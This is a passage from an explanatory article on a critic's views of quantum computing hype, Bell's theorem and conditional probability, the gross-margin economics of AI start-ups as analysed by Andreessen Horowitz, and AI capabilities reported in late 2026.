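Theorists have also reduced the number of qubits that a code-breaker would need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million. The Quantum Insider's *TQI's Top Quantum Research Stories of 2025* (2025) includes Gidney's revised figure of less than a million. PostQuantum's *Latest Quantum Research & Methods News* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company Q-CTRL published a design that would need between 190,000 and 381,000. The same month a Harvard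 group announced a decoder, a program that uses the checks to work out which errors have occurred. Its error rate was 17 times lower than that of the best existing decoder for its type of error-correcting code.

The qubit counts are estimates for machines that nobody has built. Even the lowest is about 1,800 times the 105 qubits on Google's chip. The security expert Schneier (2024) wrote in *Quantum Computing Skeptics* that nobody knew whether the problem was as hard as landing a person on the moon or on the sun. Error correction that improves with size makes the moon the better comparison, but it doesn't show when such a machine will be built.

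Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has long argued with both the field's sceptics and its promoters. In *Collaborative Refutation*, he answered two researchers who took the slow progress of quantum computing as a sign that quantum mechanics itself was wrong. He compared them to somebody in 1835 who wanted to rewrite physics because Charles Babbage had not finished his computer. But he agrees with Locklin about the hype. In *QC ethics and hype*, he complained that many of the companies making "wildly overhyped claims" were recognised leaders of the field with excellent scientists on staff.

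Aaronson has since become more urgent. He expects that the people who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break codes will at some point stop publishing, to avoid helping an attacker. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already", and called this the clearest warning he could give in public. He wants organisations to switch quickly to encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break. Starting early matters because a spy can record messages today and decrypt them once a code-breaking machine exists. An investor in the quantum company IonQ responded to his criticism of such firms by promising to post about him every day until his university fired him.

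### Entanglement and conditional probability

In the January 2026 post, Locklin also raised a more basic doubt, about entanglement. Two particles are entangled when quantum mechanics describes them only as a pair, and measurements on them show matching patterns however far apart they are. The physicist E. T. Jaynes suggested that the mystery comes from careless use of conditional probability. Locklin likes the idea partly because, he says, it "dispenses with quantum computers". He admits that he is "in no position to adjudicate" and that Aaronson may be right about entanglement.

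Jaynes's target was a theorem that John Bell published in 1964. Suppose that two distant laboratories each receive one particle, choose one of two settings and record +1 or −1. Call the settings a and b, the results A and B, and everything the particles carry from their common source λ. The rules of probability give

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | B, a, b, λ) × P(B | a, b, λ)

but Bell used

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ)

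Jaynes objected that Bell was wrong to drop B from the first factor. Learning one result can change the probability of another even if the first didn't cause the second, as with the cards in Locklin's deck.

Bell's step is sound under his assumptions. A player who knows the order of the whole deck learns nothing about the eleventh card from seeing the first ten. Similarly, if λ includes everything relevant about the particles and no influence passes between the laboratories, then knowing B and b does not change the probability of A. In 1981, Bell illustrated everyday correlation with a colleague who always wore odd socks, so anyone who saw one pink sock knew that the other was not pink. He argued that entangled particles do not behave like the socks.

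The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose each particle carries a ready answer for both settings, A or A′ in one laboratory and B or B′ in the other. Consider

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

Every answer is +1 or −1, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. S is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. The same limit applies if the answers involve local chance. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, about 2.83.

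Early experiments exceeded 2 but left loopholes. In some, a signal could have travelled between the laboratories in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. Three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment in 2015. The Delft group, with laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart, measured 2.42 in 245 trials, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, used photons and got much stronger statistics.

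Anyone who wants to keep ready-made answers must accept influences that travel faster than light, or suppose that the particles are correlated with the settings the experimenters will choose. Better conditioning doesn't avoid this choice. As a statistician quoted in Earning My Turns' *The laws of conditional probability are false* (2009) explains, ordinary conditioning assumes "a single joint distribution sitting out there", and each observation reveals part of it. In Bell's experiment, that distribution would cover all four answers, and any such distribution keeps the average of S at 2 or below.

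The same blog cites the physicist Christopher Fuchs, who treats quantum probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, which makes entanglement somewhat less strange. But Fuchs keeps the predictions of quantum mechanics, and Shor's method depends only on those.

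## Criticism of AI companies and of claims about AI

Locklin knew the AI business better than nanotechnology or quantum computing, since he had built forecasting programs for a living. In early 2020 he wrote about its finances in "Andreessen-Horowitz craps on 'AI' startups from a great height". The title refers to a report from Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, though the report is much friendlier than the title suggests. In *The New Business of AI (And How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*, Casado and Bornstein (2020) called themselves "huge believers" in AI and said the firm would keep investing in it, but warned that AI companies often didn't make money in the way software companies do.

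### Where the money went

The warning was mostly about gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. A software company writes a program once and sells it many times, so its margin is typically 60–80% or more. A consultancy needs staff for each new project, and its margin is 30–50%. The AI start-ups in the report often had margins of 50–60%.

Computing was one large cost. AI companies often spent 25% or more of their revenue on cloud services. Training a single model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and companies had to retrain as their data changed. Running the model was expensive too, because each prediction takes a long series of multiplications, while an ordinary program may only need to look something up.

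AI companies also needed more people than their investors expected. Many spent up to 10–15% of revenue on cleaning and labelling data, a figure that usually excluded their main engineers. Some had staff working alongside the model in real time, like the moderators at social media companies or the remote operators who help self-driving cars.

An AI company with $10 million in annual revenue that spent 25% on computing and 15% on data would have $6 million left. Paying staff $500,000 to handle the model's difficult cases would leave $5.5 million, a margin of 55%. A software company with the same revenue and an 80% margin would keep $8 million. The AI company would need sales of about $14.5 million to match that.

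Growth alone doesn't close the gap, because every new customer sends more data that a machine or a person has to process. Casado and Bornstein pointed out that cutting one of these costs tends to raise the other. For example, a company that wants fewer human reviewers usually has to run a more expensive model.

Rare cases make this worse. Users can type or upload almost anything, and in some products 40–50% of what customers wanted fell into the "long tail" of many requests that are each unusual. Two carmakers might both want a system that spots defects, yet need different training data because their cameras are in different places. A start-up could sign up five or ten good customers and think it had a finished product, but its engineers might then spend months handling exceptions.

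Casado and Bornstein also doubted that AI companies could easily keep competitors out. Researchers published new model designs openly, and the valuable data often belonged to the customers.

The evidence for the lower margins is thin. The AI figures came from several interviews with founders, while the software figures came from companies listed on the stock market, which are usually older and larger and have survived long enough to be listed. Some of the difference could therefore come from comparing young companies with established ones. The cost breakdown is more convincing because it gives reasons for an AI company to have lower margins at any age.

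### What Locklin added

Locklin responded that "everyone in the business knows about this". Grace (2020), in *AI*, quotes the central passage of his post, which argues that the need for human help never completely goes away, even with unlimited, perfectly labelled training data. He describes a machine-learning model as generally "man amplified", meaning that it lets a person do more but somebody still has to keep it working. He says the customer should reconsider if that takes one or more people earning half a million dollars a year. For a system that makes a few hundred human-level decisions a year, he suggests, it might be cheaper to let people decide and give them a better user interface.

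The arithmetic supports him at that scale. If a specialist earning $500,000 a year looks after a system that makes 300 decisions a year, the salary alone comes to about $1,670 per decision, before any computing costs. At three million decisions a year, it comes to 17 cents each. His argument is therefore strongest against custom-built models for small jobs and applies much less to a system that sorts millions of messages.

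Casado and Bornstein had seen extreme cases of the same problem, in which start-ups found it cheaper to process data by hand than to run a trained model. They advised founders to look for simple, high-volume tasks such as transcription and data entry. Locklin added the salary figure and suggested the plain alternative. He spoke from experience and gave no client's accounts, but the claim fits his electricity work, where he thought a power company would need months of a specialist's time.

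The cost of the half-million-dollar specialist may not even reduce the gross margin, because companies often book engineers' pay as research and development, which accountants deduct later. Casado and Bornstein told founders to track their real variable costs and not let them "hide in R&D".

Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI* accepted the firm's description of AI businesses in 2020 but called it shortsighted. It blamed the heavy service work on a lack of good infrastructure and expected the infrastructure to improve. Determined AI sold such infrastructure, so it had an interest in this forecast. The forecast was partly right, although the biggest change came from a new kind of model.

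### The firm's second opinion

Three years later Andreessen Horowitz revised its view. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) argued that the old problems were real but that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, largely avoided them.

They first restated the long-tail problem with a hypothetical cherry-picking robot. Reaching 80% accuracy might cost $20 million, 90% might cost $200 million and 95% might cost $1 billion. Each percentage point would therefore cost $18 million between 80 and 90, and $160 million between 90 and 95. A start-up that can't afford this hires people to cover the robot's failures. Its investors want growth, so it hires more people, and by the time it seeks a larger investment it has built the whole organisation around human labour.

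Generative AI was different, they argued, partly because many of its uses have no single correct answer. A picture or a chat with an artificial companion only has to please the user. Programmers who use AI to write code expect the code to work, but they correct the model as they go, so the AI company doesn't have to employ people to correct it.

This supports Locklin more than it might seem to. The person he said would never completely go away is still there, but now works for the customer. The AI company's margin improves because the customer pays for that person's time.

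The other main argument was about cost. Casado and Wang estimated that a model could make an image in one second for a tenth of a cent, while a designer would take an hour and charge at least $100. That made the model 100,000 times cheaper and 3,600 times faster. But they compared the computing cost of one image with the price of a finished job. If a person on $60 an hour spends ten minutes writing prompts and choosing among the results, the image costs about $10, which makes it only about 10 times cheaper than the designer's.

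A low cost doesn't guarantee a high margin either. A company that sells the image for one cent keeps 90% of the price. If a competitor forces the price down to 0.15 cents, the company keeps only a third. Casado and Wang conceded that the technology had no obvious built-in protection from competitors, but trusted that companies could rely on older advantages such as scale and brand.

They also listed law and therapy among the promising markets. A lawyer's client cares a great deal about correct answers, so these examples don't fit the argument that correctness matters less.

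Their best evidence was demand for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had an estimated 230 million monthly users six months after its launch and was bringing in close to $500 million a year from US subscriptions alone. They wrote that revenue growth at a few companies had outpaced even the cost of training their own models, but they didn't name the companies or give any gross margins. Their article shows that people would pay for generative AI, but not whether its sellers' gross margins exceed the 50–60% of 2020.

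Demand has continued to grow. In its 2025 survey of large companies, a16z found that spending on AI had exceeded already high forecasts and moved from trial budgets into regular ones, which counts against any suggestion that businesses were only experimenting. The survey also found that customers had become much better at combining models from several suppliers to balance cost and quality. These customers can easily move work to the cheapest supplier, so the 2020 warning about weak protection from competitors has held up.

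So has the warning about computing. On its infrastructure page, a16z calls access to computing power "still one of the biggest bottlenecks" and discusses a shift towards charging customers by use. Under a flat monthly fee, the heaviest users can cost a company more than they pay, and charging by use passes that cost on to them.

In a 2026 interview with Casado and Wang, the podcast Latent Space described AI companies' funding rounds as "compute contracts in disguise", meaning that much of investors' money goes to buying computing power. Such a company could have a healthy gross margin and still lose money, because the margin often leaves out the cost of training the next model.

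Human labour is now less of a burden on the seller, but difficult work still requires it. In *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road*, a16z advises start-ups to avoid competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by taking on complicated jobs. These often involve old computer systems and approvals from several people, and the customer can't accept an ambiguous result. This resembles the service work that Casado and Bornstein described in 2020, but a16z now recommends it as an area where small companies can compete.

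Locklin's advice about small jobs has held up less well. In 2020, a customer with an unusual problem often needed its own model and someone to maintain it. Casado and Bornstein had already noticed that companies that used one model for all customers had much lower costs than those that trained one for each. General-purpose language models take this sharing much further. A firm that makes 300 decisions a year can now rent a model for each decision, while the supplier employs the expensive specialists and spreads their pay over millions of users.

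### Smil's failed inventions

Locklin returned to AI briefly on 27 December 2025, in a review of Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation*. Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, sorts disappointing inventions into groups. Some worked but did harm, such as leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT. Airships, supersonic airliners and nuclear fission were supposed to transform the world and fell short. Others, such as fusion power and wheat that makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, sound wonderful but nobody has made them work.

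According to Locklin, Smil also "makes some disapproving sounds at the AI hypewagon" of 2023 and calls continual progress a myth. Locklin agrees, and writes that the great period of inventions that changed how people live has "mostly been over for decades". He says people still expect marvels like refrigeration and gas turbines but get only Twitter and phones that have better batteries and can call a taxi.

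Smil's cases are good evidence that progress isn't automatic, but we can't tell from them which group AI belongs to. An invention can also be useful even if it falls short of its promoters' promises. Nuclear fission supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, though it never made electricity too cheap to meter.

Locklin's own claim is harder to defend. His list of recent inventions leaves out chatbots, although ChatGPT had been out for three years and hundreds of millions of people had started using them. He could answer that chatbots haven't changed daily life as much as the refrigerator did, which was probably true in 2025. But refrigerators took decades to reach most homes, so three years is a short time in which to judge chatbots. He also repeats Smil's 2023 judgement without asking whether AI had improved since.

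The review and the passage that Grace quotes are about hype, cost and progress. Neither addresses existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Judging by his Substack page in September 2025, Locklin did not write about AI regularly that year. None of the eight posts on the page had AI in the title, though one was called "Further examples of group madness in technology".

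### AI's abilities at the end of 2026

Locklin's claim that the human never completely goes away is the easiest to compare with events. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

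A human was still involved, so Locklin's sentence still holds. But "man amplified" poorly describes a model that overtakes an expert on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

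His phrase fits software better. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

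The same engineer put the project's AI bill at about $120,000. At Locklin's figure of half a million dollars a year, three and a half months of the lead engineer's time would have cost about $146,000, more than the AI. The project was still a bargain if the engineer's estimate is right. Locklin treated the expensive specialist as a reason to avoid AI, which made sense when that person kept one small system running but makes much less sense when the same person can do most of a team's work.

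Proofs and rewrites are favourable cases, because a computer can check a proof and engineers can compare a new program with the old one. Ordinary paid work is harder to check. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, two months before Locklin's review of Smil, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a high-effort setting.

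A rough calculation with invented prices shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for each of 100 projects, or $50,000 in all. The customer could instead let an agent try each one for $20, pay somebody $50 to check each result, and hire the freelancer only for the failures. With a success rate of 2.5%, this would cost about $56,000, so the customer would save money by leaving the agent out, as Locklin advised in 2020 for small jobs. At 41.3%, the total would fall to about $36,000, even though the freelancer would still do most of the projects.

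The customer keeps that $14,000 saving. The agent's supplier receives $2,000 for the 100 attempts and must pay for its computing out of that.
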